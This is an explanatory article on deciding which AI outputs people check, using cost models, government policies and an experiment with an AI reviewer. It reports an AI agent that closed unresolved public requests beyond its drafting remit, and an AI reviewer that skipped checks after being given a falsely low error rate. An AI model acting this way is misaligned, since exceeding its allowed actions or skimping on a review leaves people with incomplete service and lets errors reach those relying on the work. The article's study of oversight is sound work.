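# Deciding which AI outputs a person should verify by the cost of being wrong

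## The rule of thumb: check when an error would cost much

Generative AI systems such as ChatGPT produce text, code and images much faster than a person can check them, and some of this output is wrong. A common approach is to check only the outputs in which a mistake would do a lot of harm. This is consequence-based triage, which means deciding which outputs to verify, and how thoroughly, by the harm an error would do. Universities teach versions of it to students, and governments include it in guidance for their staff.

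An early version of this rule is a flowchart by Aleksandr Tiulkanov, a lawyer who works on AI and data policy. Royal Roads University, which reproduces the chart for its students, dates it to January 2023, shortly after ChatGPT's release. UNESCO reprinted it that April in a guide to ChatGPT in higher education. Emma Sabzalieva and Arianna Valentini wrote the guide, according to University College Dublin's *UNESCO Quick Start Guide* page.

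Users of the chart "Is it safe to use ChatGPT for your task?" answer a series of questions. As worded in Capilano University's library guide *AI inaccuracy*, the first question is whether it matters if the output is true. If it doesn't, ChatGPT is safe to use. If it does, the user needs the expertise to verify the output, and without it the use is unsafe. The user must also be able and willing to take full legal and moral responsibility for any inaccuracy they miss. If they are, the result is "possible", with an instruction to verify every word and sentence.

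### A poem, a meeting and a dose

Suppose someone asks ChatGPT for a birthday poem for a colleague. The poem doesn't need to be true, so the sender can skip the check. The stakes of an output are the harm or loss that follows if it is wrong and someone acts on it. If the poem makes the colleague a year too old, the harm is a moment's embarrassment.

Peter Purgathofer objected even to this easy case in a February 2023 blog post, pointing out that many outputs are neither true nor false. His example was a song that ChatGPT wrote in the style of Nick Cave, which Cave disliked intensely. The song was probably just bad, and the chart has no branch for bad outputs. Purgathofer also thought the word "safe" was dangerously loose, since people type private matters into a commercial company's product. Checking the output does not solve that privacy problem. The first problem is easily fixed by replacing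 the question about truth with one that applies to songs as well as statistics, which is what would happen if the output were no good.

It is harder to decide whether a meeting summary needs checking. Microsoft's design guidance *Define good output quality* includes an example in which a team discusses delaying a launch but decides nothing. The AI summary wrongly records a decision to delay until the next quarter and names Alex as the person who will update the roadmap. The error does no harm if nobody reads the summary, but if a manager reads it and tells customers about the delay, the team will have a serious problem to fix. The harm depends on what other people later do with the summary, which the person who has it may not know.

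Verification is the work of finding out whether an output is correct. Someone who attended the meeting can compare the summary with their own notes in a minute or two, while someone who missed it has to play the recording or ask a colleague. For written material in general, the Government of British Columbia's *How to review generative AI outputs* lists names, dates, figures, references to laws, quotations and citations as details to check against official or original sources. Staff should also confirm that cited sources are real and relevant, because an AI system's links can lead nowhere or to unrelated material.

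Reading the text through for sense is a much weaker test, since the errors tend to look reasonable. In *Evaluating and lowering AI hallucination cost*, the consultant John D. Cook gives the example of an AI system that gets the capital of Illinois wrong. It might answer Chicago, but it wouldn't answer Seattle. A meeting summary that wrongly reports a decision to delay a launch is plausible in the same way, because people do make such decisions in meetings. A participant who skims the summary and files it shows overreliance, which means accepting AI output that is wrong. The aim is appropriate reliance, which means accepting what is right and rejecting what is wrong.

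Suppose a parent asks ChatGPT how much of a painkiller to give a small child. Truth matters here and the parent has no medical training, so Tiulkanov's chart leads to "unsafe". A nurse with the same question can go on to "possible" but must then verify the answer. The verdict on the parent may be too strict, because the parent can quickly check the dose on the leaflet in the box without any expertise. The chart doesn't distinguish between being able to verify an answer and being an expert in the subject.

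An error in the dose is also harder to undo than an error in the poem or the summary. The sender of the poem can apologise, and the author of the summary can circulate a correction if somebody notices the error in time, but nobody can take back a dose that a child has swallowed.

Tiulkanov's chart leaves out the error rate, the share of outputs of a given kind that are wrong before anyone checks them. If a tool gets one dose in a thousand wrong and one meeting summary in five, the user follows the same path through the chart as if those rates were reversed, although an hour of checking would turn up very different numbers of mistakes. The chart also has only two levels of checking, none or every word, while most office work falls somewhere between. The City of San Jose's *San Jose Generative AI Guidelines* are closer to how people usually put the rule: the level of caution should correspond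 to the level of risk.

Even the instruction to verify can be left out when guidance is adapted. An adaptation by UA Data7, a university data-science group, leads users to "safe" if they can verify the output and understand their responsibility for errors, with no instruction to verify it. Someone who reads only that version could conclude that they don't need to check the output as long as they are able to.

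### What checking costs

Cook sorts tasks on a chart with the cost of an error along the bottom and the cost of validation, his term for verification, up the side. Image generation goes in the bottom left corner because a faulty picture usually does little harm and a glance is enough to judge it. Text-to-speech goes somewhere in the lower half because listening to the audio takes little effort, while the cost of a mistake depends on what the listeners expect. Code could go anywhere on the chart. An experienced programmer who could have written the program unaided should find its faults fairly easily, but Cook thinks it a bad idea for a non-programmer to generate code for a safety-critical system. The corner to avoid is the top right, where errors are consequential and validation is difficult. For tasks there, Cook recommends making errors less harmful or validation easier. Cook gives no measurements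 and runs a consultancy that sells help with this, so the chart is best taken as an aid to thinking.

The two charts lead to different advice when there is a lot to check. Suppose a hospital pharmacist asks an AI system for a table of starting doses for 300 medicines. Truth matters, and the pharmacist has the expertise and is willing to answer for mistakes, so Tiulkanov's chart leads to "possible", with every entry to verify. On Cook's chart, the table falls in the top right corner, because a wrong dose could kill a patient and checking would take ten hours at two minutes an entry. That may be no quicker than compiling the table from the reference book. Following Cook, the pharmacist would change the job before relying on the table, perhaps by having ordinary software compare each entry with the hospital's drug database and reading only the mismatches.

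Cook's chart seems more useful here than Tiulkanov's because it recognizes that a check may not be worth someone's while even when they are competent to do it. But it has no axis for the error rate either. Simple algebra can combine the error rate, the stakes and the effort of a check.

A similar calculation explains why nobody checks everything. People use these tools to save time, and checking uses up some of the time saved. Civil Service World's *What opportunities does AI present for the civil service?* reports a staff survey in which about 26% of British civil servants said AI saves them more than an hour a week. For those who save less, an extra hour of checking each week would cancel the gain, unless their answers already account for the checking they do.

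Deadlines make it worse. UK Government Communications' *The Mitigating ‘Hidden’ AI Risks Toolkit* (2025) describes an analyst, Nithya, who has to write an urgent briefing on a policy she hardly knows. She pastes in AI output after a quick look for obvious errors, without comparing it with official sources, and colleagues soon cite it. Nithya is fictional, like the toolkit's other characters, so her story is evidence only of what officials worry about. The toolkit also lists obstacles to good oversight, including users who want to go faster and see checking as a waste of time. Those users have a point, at least for outputs where little can go wrong.

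Some employers nevertheless tell staff to check everything. The Australian Department of Finance instructs staff to review all AI outputs, in guidance that Digital Watch's *Australian Finance Department releases internal AI guidance* dates to March and April 2026. The City of San Francisco's *San Francisco Generative AI Guidelines* (2025) sort uses by risk, with different precautions and disclosure duties, but their general rule is still that employees review output thoroughly every time. The State of Oregon (2026) forbids its staff to use output from Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant, without human review, and treats sending an email as a sign that the sender has reviewed it.

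Oregon's rule makes it clear who is to blame for a bad email, but it can do little about how carefully employees read each one. An employee with many emails to send and little time will read some closely and glance at the others, probably choosing between them by what could go wrong. Staff who are required to check everything will therefore still prioritize, but without advice on how to do it.

### Judging an output and judging a use

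A nurse deciding whether to check an AI-generated dose is judging a single output. A hospital that bans such doses, or allows them only with a pharmacist's signature, is judging a whole class of uses before any output exists. These are different tasks that go wrong in different ways, though people describe both as checking according to risk.

The University of Regensburg's *The responsible Use of Generative AI According to the UNESCO International Institute* sorts uses of AI into classes, based on questions like those in Tiulkanov's chart. Students and staff may use AI "uncritically" for brainstorming, first translations and templates for quiz questions. They may use it to summarise articles, analyse data or simplify code if they can check the results and take responsibility for them. They should not use it to grade theses without human review or to make automated decisions on applications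 and scholarships. Each class is a risk tier, which is a group of uses that carry the same review duties under a law or policy. Canada and the European Union have binding rules based on risk tiers.

When people decide in advance what must be checked, they can take their time, consult a lawyer, and set a safeguard that still applies when staff are busy. For example, the British Home Office's *SEGAS-00020 Use AI*, an engineering standard last updated in March 2026, requires a suitably qualified person to review and approve all AI-assisted code before it goes into live use, however trivial the change may look to the programmer who made it.

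The weakness is that a single tier includes outputs with very different stakes. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the use of generative artificial intelligence* lists an email inviting colleagues to a team-building event as an example of low risk, and a summary of client information as an example of higher risk. Those ratings are surely right on average. But if the AI system wrongly adds to the invitation that the lunch contains no nuts, and a colleague with an allergy believes it, a low-risk use has produced a dangerous output that only someone who reads that email could catch.

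A use may also be rated low-risk because somebody else is supposed to check the output. Canada's other example of low risk is editing a draft that will go through further reviews and approvals. In Regensburg's uncritical uses, people likewise develop the first draft further by hand. Both ratings are sensible as long as the later reader reads the text carefully. If that reader assumes the first one checked it, nobody has verified the text, and the low rating was a mistake.

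The rule takes a stricter form in the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Use of Agentic Artificial Intelligence*, which the Treasury Board Secretariat published in May 2026 for federal staff. The guide covers AI agents, which can send messages, approve requests, spend money and update records. The people who design a process must include a step where a human reviews or confirms any such action, unless the expected impact is "demonstrably low" and the action is "trivially reversible".

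An action can skip review only if it meets both conditions, and whoever wants to skip the review must show that it does. On Tiulkanov's chart, the birthday poem goes out unchecked. Under the Canadian rule, an agent would need someone's approval to email the poem by itself, because an email is hard to call back even though a bad poem does next to no harm. The agent would also need approval to save the meeting summary over an old version in a shared folder. Anyone can restore the old file, but nobody has shown that a false decision in the summary would be harmless. Adding a tag to a document might meet both conditions.

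A designer can still misjudge the impact. In one of the guide's illustrative cases, an agent is meant only to draft replies to members of the public and send their requests to the right team. Drafting a reply looks harmless to anyone who doesn't know that certain reply actions in the ticketing system also mark a request as resolved. During a busy period, the agent starts closing requests that nobody has dealt with, and some people receive incomplete service until employees reopen the cases.

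A formal approval step is only a start. The same guide warns that workload pressure can, over time, lead employees to treat an agent's recommendations as decisions. It also calls for a plan that covers how much oversight an agent will need, who will provide it and how to deal with reviewers' fatigue.

How far anyone should trust consequence-based triage depends on three things. The first is whether the rule is sound, since the stakes are only one factor in whether a check is worth the effort. The second is whether people follow it by checking more carefully when more is at risk, or instead check whatever is quick to check and accept the rest without checking. The third is whether they can see the stakes when they choose what to check, which the person filing the meeting summary in Microsoft's hypothetical example could not.

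## A model of checking: how much verification the stakes justify

The simplest way to decide whether to check an output is to compare the cost of checking it with the expected cost of accepting it unchecked. Suppose a check catches every error, and an accepted error costs a times as much as a check. If the output has a chance w of being right, accepting it unchecked has an expected cost of a × (1 − w) checks, compared with 1 for checking it. Accepting it unchecked is therefore cheaper only when w is greater than 1 − 1/a.

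If a participant can check the meeting summary in two minutes and a false decision in it would take 40 minutes to sort out, a is 20, and the participant should accept the summary unchecked only if it has more than a 95% chance of being right. If customers would hear of the false decision and sorting it out would take 2,000 minutes, a is 1,000 and the threshold is 99.9%. A summary with a 99% chance of being right can therefore go unchecked in the first case but not in the second.

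*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) describes a rule of this kind that Chow published in 1970 for classifiers, which are programs that sort items into categories. The program should give an answer only if the answer's chance of being right is above 1 − c, where c is the cost of declining to answer as a fraction of the cost of a wrong answer. If c is 0.2, the threshold is 80%, and a chance of 88% leads to the same decision as a chance of 96%. A rough estimate of how often an AI system is wrong is therefore enough to apply the rule, as long as it puts the system clearly on one side of the threshold.

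### Accept, check or reject

A user can also discard an output without checking it, then ask again or do the work by hand. *When to Trust the Cheap Check* (Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues, 2026) includes this option in a model with two kinds of check. The first takes little effort, such as a rating by another AI system, and gives each answer a score between 0 and 1. The second takes more effort, such as inspection by a person, and settles whether the answer is right.

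Suppose the score is the true chance w that the answer is right. Accepting the answer still costs a × (1 − w) on average, and the costly check still costs 1. Rejecting the answer costs b × w on average, where b is the cost of throwing away a right answer. The best policy is to choose the option with the lowest average cost, which means rejecting answers that score below 1/b, accepting those above 1 − 1/a and checking the ones in between. With a = 20 and b = 5, the user rejects anything below 20%, accepts anything above 95% and checks the rest.

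If checks take too long, there may be no answers worth checking. Suppose a right answer is worth 60 minutes to the user and acting on a wrong one does 600 minutes of damage. If a check takes 10 minutes, an answer is worth checking when its chance of being right is between about 17% and 98%. If a check takes 55 minutes, no answer is worth checking, and the user does best to accept those with a better than 91% chance of being right and ignore the rest. *AI-Augmented Research* (Kuhle, 2026) derives the same kind of thresholds for readers deciding whether to rely on a research paper.

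In Kuhle's model, AI makes papers easier to write, but readers have no more time to read them. With more papers to choose from, readers give up more when they spend an hour checking one. They therefore check a shrinking share of papers and judge the rest by the author's reputation. Something similar probably happens to an office worker whose AI assistant doubles the number of drafts to read, even if the stakes of each draft stay the same.

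These policies need a decent estimate of w. Kiyani and colleagues distinguish two qualities in a score. It is calibrated if it matches how often answers are right, so that answers scoring 90% are right 90% of the time. It is sharp if it is often close to 0% or 100%. A program that gives every answer the average success rate as its score is perfectly calibrated but useless for choosing what to check.

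One selective method uses quick scores to decide which steps need a full check, and adjusts its two score thresholds as results come in. On Sudoku puzzles, a language model reached 44.2% accuracy when every step got a full check, which took 5.32 checks per puzzle. The selective method reached 43.1% with 2.87 checks, and quick scores alone reached 33.6%. The method saved fewer checks on the hardest math problems tested, where the scores were less decisive. It reached 60% accuracy with 2 full checks per problem, compared with 63.5% with 2.8. Selective checking can evidently work well, but this method chooses what to check only by the score, so it treats a doubtful answer that matters a lot the same as one that hardly matters.

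### How long to keep checking

So far a check has been something that either happens or doesn't, and that never misses. In practice people can read a draft for two minutes or for twenty, and they miss more in two. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, works out how long a worker should spend checking an AI draft, given four quantities:

- q, the error rate, which here is the chance that the draft contains an error
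- κ (kappa), the average number of minutes it takes to find an error that is there
- R, the number of minutes it takes to repair an error once found
- c, the number of minutes an escaped error costs whoever has to deal with it later.

Lijo assumes that an error the worker hasn't found yet is as likely to turn up in the next minute of checking as in any earlier one. The chance that the worker still hasn't found a given error after V minutes of checking is then e^(−V/κ), where e is about 2.718. If κ is 5, a five-minute check misses 37% of errors, a ten-minute check 14% and a fifteen-minute check 5%.

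The average total cost of a draft, in minutes, from the start of the check onwards is:

V + qR + q(c − R)e^(−V/κ)

V is the time spent checking. Every error costs at least R, which adds qR on average, where q is the chance that the output is wrong. An error that checking misses costs c instead, which is c − R more, and the chance of such an error is q × e^(−V/κ).

Each additional minute of checking finds about 1/κ of the remaining errors, and each error found saves c − R minutes. Before any checking, a share q of drafts contain errors, so the first minute of checking saves about q(c − R)/κ minutes. This is more than the minute spent only if q is above κ/(c − R), a threshold Lijo calls q†. If q is below q†, the worker shouldn't check at all.

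Above it, the worker should continue until another minute would save exactly a minute. Errors then remain in a share q† of drafts, so q × e^(−V/κ) = q†. Solving for V gives the best checking time:

V = κ ln(q/q†)

Here ln is the natural logarithm. Suppose an error takes 5 minutes to find on average and 10 minutes to repair, and 5% of drafts contain one. The table gives the answers for three levels of stakes.

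| Cost of an escaped error (c) | Error rate above which checking pays (q†) | Best checking time | Drafts with an escaped error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 minutes | 10% | 0 minutes | 5% |
| 600 minutes | 0.85% | 8.9 minutes | 0.85% |
| 6,000 minutes | 0.08% | 20.5 minutes | 0.08% |

If an undetected error would waste an hour, the worker should send the draft unchecked and accept an average loss of 3 minutes, because a nine-minute check would raise the average total, including checking time, to nearly 10. If an undetected error would waste ten hours, the worker should do the check, which cuts the average total from 30 minutes to about 14.

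Higher stakes do justify more checking, as the rule of thumb implies, but the amount grows with the logarithm of the stakes. Raising the stakes from 600 to 6,000 minutes adds less than 12 minutes of checking, and another tenfold increase adds about the same, because every 11.5 minutes of search cuts the remaining errors to a tenth. An employee who takes "caution should correspond to risk" to mean spending ten times as long checking a draft with ten times the stakes would waste most of that time.

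### What the stakes leave out

In Lijo's formula, the stakes matter only in combination with the error rate, q. When the stakes are 600 minutes and q is 5%, raising either one tenfold increases the best checking time to about 20 minutes. Sorting drafts by stakes alone can therefore lead someone to check the wrong one. A draft with 6,000 minutes at stake needs no check if only one such draft in 2,000 is wrong, while a draft with 600 minutes at stake and a 5% error rate needs nine minutes of checking.

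The best checking time also depends on how hard errors are to find, rising at first and then falling as they get harder. With stakes of 600 minutes and an error rate of 5% again, the worker should check for 3.4 minutes if errors take one minute to find on average. If they take ten minutes, the best checking time rises to 10.8 minutes. At twenty it falls to 7.8, and at thirty it is zero, because each minute of search finds too little to justify checking at all.

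Stopping there would be odd, since the worker would be sending out drafts with an average loss of 30 minutes each. If the job takes 20 minutes by hand and the worker seldom gets it wrong, it makes more sense to reject the draft and do the job by hand. On Cook's chart, this is a case where errors are consequential and validation is difficult, and the arithmetic supports Cook's advice to change the task. A worker who followed a simple rule to check when the stakes are high would continue a search that isn't worth the time.

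A check is also worthless if its result can't change what anyone does. If a team will delay its launch whatever the meeting summary contains, checking the summary can't improve that decision, however much money depends on the launch. According to *Decision-making in the diagnosis of tuberculous meningitis*, a medical test, too, is useful only if the result is likely to influence how doctors manage the patient. The article draws on work by Pauker and Kassirer, who defined a threshold probability of disease at which a doctor with no further tests available is indifferent between treating and not treating. If a patient's probability of disease would stay above that threshold even after a negative result, the doctor will treat the patient whatever the result.

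Chu and Huang (2026), in *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?*, measured how often AI models pay for such tests. They gave seven models simulated collaborations with imperfect partners and specified all the probabilities and costs, so they could calculate the best choice exactly. In one group of 74 scenarios, a model could pay to test one of two partners before the work began. In 32 of these scenarios, no test was worth its fee, but the seven models bought a total of 108 tests. Of those tests, 61 would have been worthless even for free, because they could refine the model's estimate of the partner but could not improve any later choice.

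Other tests were useful but cost more than they saved. In one scenario, an archive team could pay 0.30 to test a junior source, which would reduce its expected later losses by only 0.046. Six of the seven models bought the test. The exception, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, bought no unnecessary tests in any of the 32 scenarios, while Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 bought one in 29 of them. Frequent checking is therefore poor evidence that a person or system is checking well. Some models also made the opposite mistake. Claude Haiku 4.5, for example, skipped the test in 8 of the 42 scenarios where one was worthwhile.

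Lijo's model leaves this problem out by assuming that the worker repairs every error they find, but it includes a milder form through the time repairs take. If missing an error wastes 600 minutes and repairing it takes 590, finding it saves only ten minutes, and checking doesn't save time overall unless more than half of all drafts are wrong.

### Why better AI makes people faster before it makes them more accurate

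The last column of the table shows that once checking is worthwhile, the share of drafts that go out with an error is q†, which depends on κ, c and R but not on the AI system's error rate.

Suppose an employer replaces a system that gets 20% of drafts wrong with one that gets 2% wrong, with 600 minutes at stake. A worker who knows both error rates should cut the checking time from 15.8 minutes to 4.3. In both cases 0.85% of drafts still go out with an error, because at that rate the worker would expect another minute of checking to save less than a minute.

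Accuracy improves only after the error rate falls below 0.85%. If a third system gets 0.2% of drafts wrong, the worker should stop checking, and 0.2% will go out with an error. Above that threshold, a better system mostly saves time rather than reducing mistakes. It may still be worth buying, but a manager who expects fewer customer complaints could be disappointed.

Making errors easier to find reduces both escaped errors and the best checking time. If links to the exact page behind each figure halve the time it takes to find an error, the share of drafts with an escaped error also halves, to 0.42%. At an initial error rate of 5%, the best checking time falls from 8.9 minutes to 6.2. Lijo lists this among the model's predictions but did not test it.

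### Overtrust and undertrust

The worker in these examples knows the error rate. Someone who underestimates it overtrusts the system, and someone who overestimates it undertrusts the system. In Lijo's model, these two mistakes have very different costs.

In the earlier example of drafts with a 5% error rate and 600 minutes at stake, a worker following the best policy loses about 14 minutes a draft on average, including checking time. A worker who believes the error rate is 0.5%, a tenth of the true rate, won't check at all and will lose an average of 30 minutes a draft, nearly 16 more than necessary. One who believes it is 50%, ten times the true rate, will check for about 20 minutes and lose only 7 more than necessary.

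The gap is wider if the drafts are worse. Lijo's general formula for the extra loss, which holds as long as the worker does some checking, is κ(m − 1 − ln m), where m is the true error rate divided by the worker's estimate. At a true error rate of 10%, underestimating it tenfold loses 33.5 minutes a draft, while overestimating it tenfold loses 7. Underestimating loses more because it multiplies the number of escaped errors by m, while overestimating adds checking time only in proportion to the logarithm of the overestimate.

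Overtrust can still look like efficiency. In that last example, the overtrusting worker finishes each draft about 12 minutes sooner than a worker who knows the true rate. A manager who looks only at hours worked would prefer the faster worker and miss the burden on whoever has to deal with the errors.

Qi and Wang (2026), in *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration*, find a similar asymmetry in a different model, where workers with limited time choose how much effort to put into each project. If workers overrate the AI system, they can withdraw so much effort that upgrading to a more capable system makes the combined results worse. If they underrate it, upgrades still help, but more slowly. Qi and Wang add that a firm may sometimes profit from underrating, because workers then put more effort into fewer projects and the firm spends less on running the AI. The asymmetry is more believable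 because it appears in two models with different assumptions, but neither model is evidence of how much people actually overtrust AI.

### How many audits before checking can stop

When the error rate is below q†, it is best not to check at all. But it is hard to know that the rate is that low. Someone has to audit drafts of the kind in question, because published test scores come from other tasks.

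If the true error rate were q†, the chance that an auditor would find no errors in k drafts would be (1 − q†)^k. To conclude with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than q†, the auditor needs this chance to be 5% or less. At stakes of 600 minutes, where q† is 0.85%, the auditor has to check 352 drafts and find no errors. The number of drafts required is roughly 3 divided by q†.

Unlike the checking time, the number of audits grows roughly in proportion to the stakes, from 29 for stakes of 60 minutes to nearly 3,600 for stakes of 6,000. The audits also have to be thorough, since a nine-minute check in this example misses about one error in six. At 20 minutes each, 352 audits would take 117 hours. That might be worthwhile for a team that handles thousands of similar drafts, but a person who writes a few briefings a month would probably never finish, and could hardly justify skipping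 the check because the last dozen drafts were fine.

Someone who stops checking altogether has no way to notice if the error rate rises. The method that Kiyani and colleagues tested therefore still sends a small random share of high-scoring answers to the more thorough check. An office could do the same by checking a few randomly chosen drafts each week, including low-stakes ones.

### A test on AI reviewers

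Lijo tested parts of the model on AI systems that review other AI systems' work. The systems reviewed short draft briefs, each with nine figures: the revenue, net income and operating margin of three companies for the quarter that ended in June 2026. The companies filed these accounts after the systems' training data were collected, so the systems could not have memorised the answers. Each draft was either correct or contained one wrong figure that Lijo had planted, such as one with two digits swapped or one from the wrong period.

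The reviewer, Claude Sonnet 5.5, could look up one line of a company's accounts at a time, and nine lookups covered everything. Its instructions counted each lookup as 3 minutes of work and each missed error as ten hours of lost time. A complete check therefore took 27 minutes and was worth making if the error rate was above 4.5%. Lijo fixed the hypotheses and analysis after a pilot and before the main run of 540 sessions, but did not register them externally.

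In 120 reviews, Lijo told the reviewer the drafter's true error rate. The reviewer made more lookups as the rate rose, as the model predicts, but used either no lookups or all nine in 96% of the reviews. At an error rate of 2%, the reviewer checked nothing in three-quarters of the reviews. At 5%, where a full check and no check cost nearly the same, the reviewer checked every line in 54% of them, and at 10% or higher, in all of them.

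Partial checks were useful, so checking everything or nothing was not ideal. In a separate test on drafts with planted errors, Lijo limited the number of lookups, and the reviewer caught 32% of the errors with one lookup, 48% with three and all of them with nine. Lijo estimates that one lookup would have been better than either extreme by less than a minute per draft at a 2% error rate and by about four minutes at 5%. The reviewer therefore lost little by using something close to the simple threshold rule.

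The clearest result was that the reviewer checked too little when it was told the drafts were more reliable than they were. Lijo gave it 40 drafts from a batch with a 30% error rate but told it the rate was 3%. It made no lookups in 29 of the 40 reviews, whereas it had always made at least one when given the true rate. Wrong figures got through in 22.5% of the drafts, compared with none when it was given the true rate. Based on the time values in the instructions, the reviewer saved 21 minutes of checking per draft but let through errors that lost 135 minutes per draft.

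The reviewer missed all of these errors because it didn't open the lines of the accounts that exposed them. Whenever it did open such a line, it corrected the figure. Warning it to treat the stated 3% error rate as unverified made little difference, and 17.5% of briefs still went out wrong. In 26 of the 40 reviews with this warning, the reviewer described the rate as unverified and then checked nothing.

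One review in the experiment also turned out to be unnecessary. The drafting model, Claude Haiku 5.5, made no errors of its own in 140 briefs. Having Sonnet review Haiku's drafts cost 2.2 times as much as having Sonnet write the briefs alone, took 3.2 times as long and corrected nothing. At the experiment's 4.5% threshold, about 67 clean audits would have been enough to justify dropping the review.

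It is hard to say how far these results apply beyond the test. The reviewer had the costs in its instructions and acted on them, which shows that it can do the arithmetic, but a human reviewer seldom has such numbers. All the reviews came from one model on one kind of task, and the experiment could detect only large effects. Because nine lookups caught every error, the experiment also couldn't test the prediction that better AI leaves the share of escaped errors unchanged. Claude also helped Lijo run the experiment and draft the paper.

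### Which results depend on the assumptions

In Lijo's simplified model, a draft contains at most one error that matters, repairs always work, and the worker never mistakes a correct figure for an error. The worker also cares only about the average total loss, so a one-in-a-hundred chance of losing 6,000 minutes is no worse than a certain loss of 60 minutes. A hospital or a bank might well consider the small chance of a large loss worse.

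The formulas depend most on the assumption about how the search works. Lijo first assumed that every minute of checking is equally likely to turn up a remaining error, then tried two alternatives, in which errors become easier or harder to find over time. Under these alternatives, the logarithmic rule for checking time failed, and the share of escaped errors no longer stayed constant as the AI improved. Workers who overtrusted the AI were still faster and less accurate in 11 of the 12 comparisons, and in the other they were neither slower nor more accurate. Lijo also proves that, whatever the pattern of search, underestimating the error rate never leads a worker to check more.

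The formulas also assume that the worker sets aside a fixed time and uses all of it. If the worker instead stops at the first error, slightly fewer errors escape when the AI is worse. At stakes of 600 minutes, 0.84% of drafts have an escaped error when the AI gets 2% of drafts wrong, and 0.60% do when it gets 30% wrong.

Lijo collected no data on people, but *Effects of magnification modes and location cues on visual inspection performance* reports an experiment in which 28 people looked for targets in images. Their search times closely fitted the kind of curve that Lijo assumes, except that on the fitted curve nobody finds anything for about the first 50 seconds. If reading a draft is similar, a very short check is nearly useless. However, looking for a shape in an image is a fairly different task from looking for a false statement in a report.

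A more serious problem is that people may get worse at spotting errors as errors become rare. According to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, Wolfe and colleagues found that people missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. This is consistent with the model, in which a sensible worker also searches less when errors are rare and so misses a larger share of them. But *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) analyses the effect as a shift in criterion, the amount of evidence people want before they report a target. Someone who has read 300 clean drafts might look straight at a wrong figure and accept it, which Lijo's AI reviewer never did. The time needed to find an error would then rise as the AI improves, but Lijo treats it as fixed.

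The model also needs a figure for c, the cost of an escaped error, which Lijo leaves to the user. That figure depends on whose costs are counted, so *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models the worker and the institution separately. An employee who will bear only 60 of the 600 minutes has no reason to check the draft at all when the error rate is 5%.

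## Review policies in banks and drug companies

When an employer lets workers decide what to check, they check as much as suits them. In *Delegation and Verification Under AI*, Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi model a worker who can do a task by hand or give it to an AI system, and who can then check the AI's result or pass it on unchecked. The worker chooses the option that is best for them, considering their own time and what they would lose if the result were wrong. The institution usually loses more from a wrong result, but the worker doesn't take that extra loss into account.

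In the model, the worker's gain from checking an AI output is:

error rate × (worker's stake × chance that a redo is right − cost of a redo) × chance of finding the error − cost of the check

The worker's stake is what they gain from a right result plus what they lose from a wrong one. This is much the same trade-off as in Lijo's formula, but the worker and the institution weigh different stakes.

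Suppose the employer loses 600 minutes to a missed error and the worker loses 60, perhaps to apologies and explanations. As in the earlier example, 5% of drafts contain an error, which takes 5 minutes to find on average and 10 to repair. Even a check certain to find the error would be worth only 2.5 minutes a draft to the worker, because it saves 50 minutes in 5% of drafts. The first minute of a real check finds less than a fifth of the errors, so it is worth less than half a minute, and the worker does best not to check. For the employer, finding every error would be worth 29.5 minutes a draft, and the best check takes nearly nine minutes.

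That nine-minute check would save the employer about 16 minutes a draft, even counting the worker's time as its own, but would leave the worker nearly 7 minutes worse off. Hiring people who find errors faster would not solve the problem, because with these stakes no worker, however quick, has reason to spend more than 55 seconds checking a draft.

### Twelve seconds' difference in skill

Huang and colleagues prove that the worker's best choice changes at sharp thresholds, so two people with almost the same ability can work quite differently. Suppose the AI system gets 20% of drafts wrong, an error still loses the worker 60 minutes, and the task takes 30 minutes by hand. Before checking anything, the worker must spend two minutes finding and opening the sources. After that, one worker needs 4.3 minutes on average to find an error and a colleague needs 4.5, a difference of 12 seconds.

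Either worker loses an average of 12 minutes on an unchecked draft. The quicker worker can reduce this to 11.9 by checking for about three and a half minutes once the sources are open. The colleague's best check would raise it to 12.1, so the colleague sends every draft unchecked. Errors remain in 8.6% of the quicker worker's drafts and 20% of the colleague's. Both know the true error rate, and neither is careless or overconfident.

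The two minutes of preparation matter here. In the basic version of the model, checking needs no preparation, and a worker who has just crossed the threshold checks for only a few seconds. The abrupt change in that version comes when a worker switches from working by hand to using AI. Suppose the same two people have a task that takes ten minutes by hand, which they always get right, and the sources are already open. The slower checker does the task by hand. The quicker checker saves a few seconds on average by using the AI system and checking its draft for three and a half minutes, but lets errors through in 8.6% of drafts. The employer loses about 56 minutes per task on the quicker checker and 10 on the slower one.

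Huang and colleagues also find in their examples that skill at checking can lower the quality of someone's work if it is enough to make delegation attractive but not enough to make it safe. A more capable AI system can also lower quality, because people who are poor at checking become more inclined to stop doing the work by hand.

Huang and colleagues illustrate how to estimate the model's quantities with one clinician's readings of 38 chest X-rays. The clinician matched the experts on all 14 possible findings in 17 cases when working alone and in 15 with AI help, and took about a third less time with the help. The AI system alone matched them in 14 cases. This pattern fits the model, but a difference of two cases could easily be chance, and Huang and colleagues don't present it as a test.

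An employer could narrow the gap by making workers bear more of the loss from errors. In the 5% example, the worker's own loss would have to exceed 110 minutes before any checking was worthwhile. If the employer can observe checking, it can also reward it, which leads more workers in the model to check. In the model, the reward goes to real effort, but workers rewarded for opening sources may open them without reading them.

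Alternatively, the organisation can decide what needs checking and who checks it. It can also gather evidence that individual workers can't. If 200 people each write two similar drafts a week, their employer has 400 drafts after one week, enough for the 352 audits in the earlier example.

### The FDA's two factors

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether companies may sell a medicine, has proposed such a policy for drug companies. Its draft guidance, *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025), covers how much evidence a company needs before it relies on an AI model's output about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality. The guidance is not binding, and the FDA lists it as not for implementation. Bilodeau reported in *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?* (July 2026) that turnover among the agency's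 leaders had made the pace of its AI plans uncertain.

A company starts by writing down the question that the model will help to answer. It then describes exactly what the model will do and what other evidence will bear on the same question. Only after that does it rate the model risk, which combines two factors:

- model influence, which is how much the AI output contributes to the decision compared with the other evidence
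- decision consequence, which is how serious the outcome would be if the decision were wrong.

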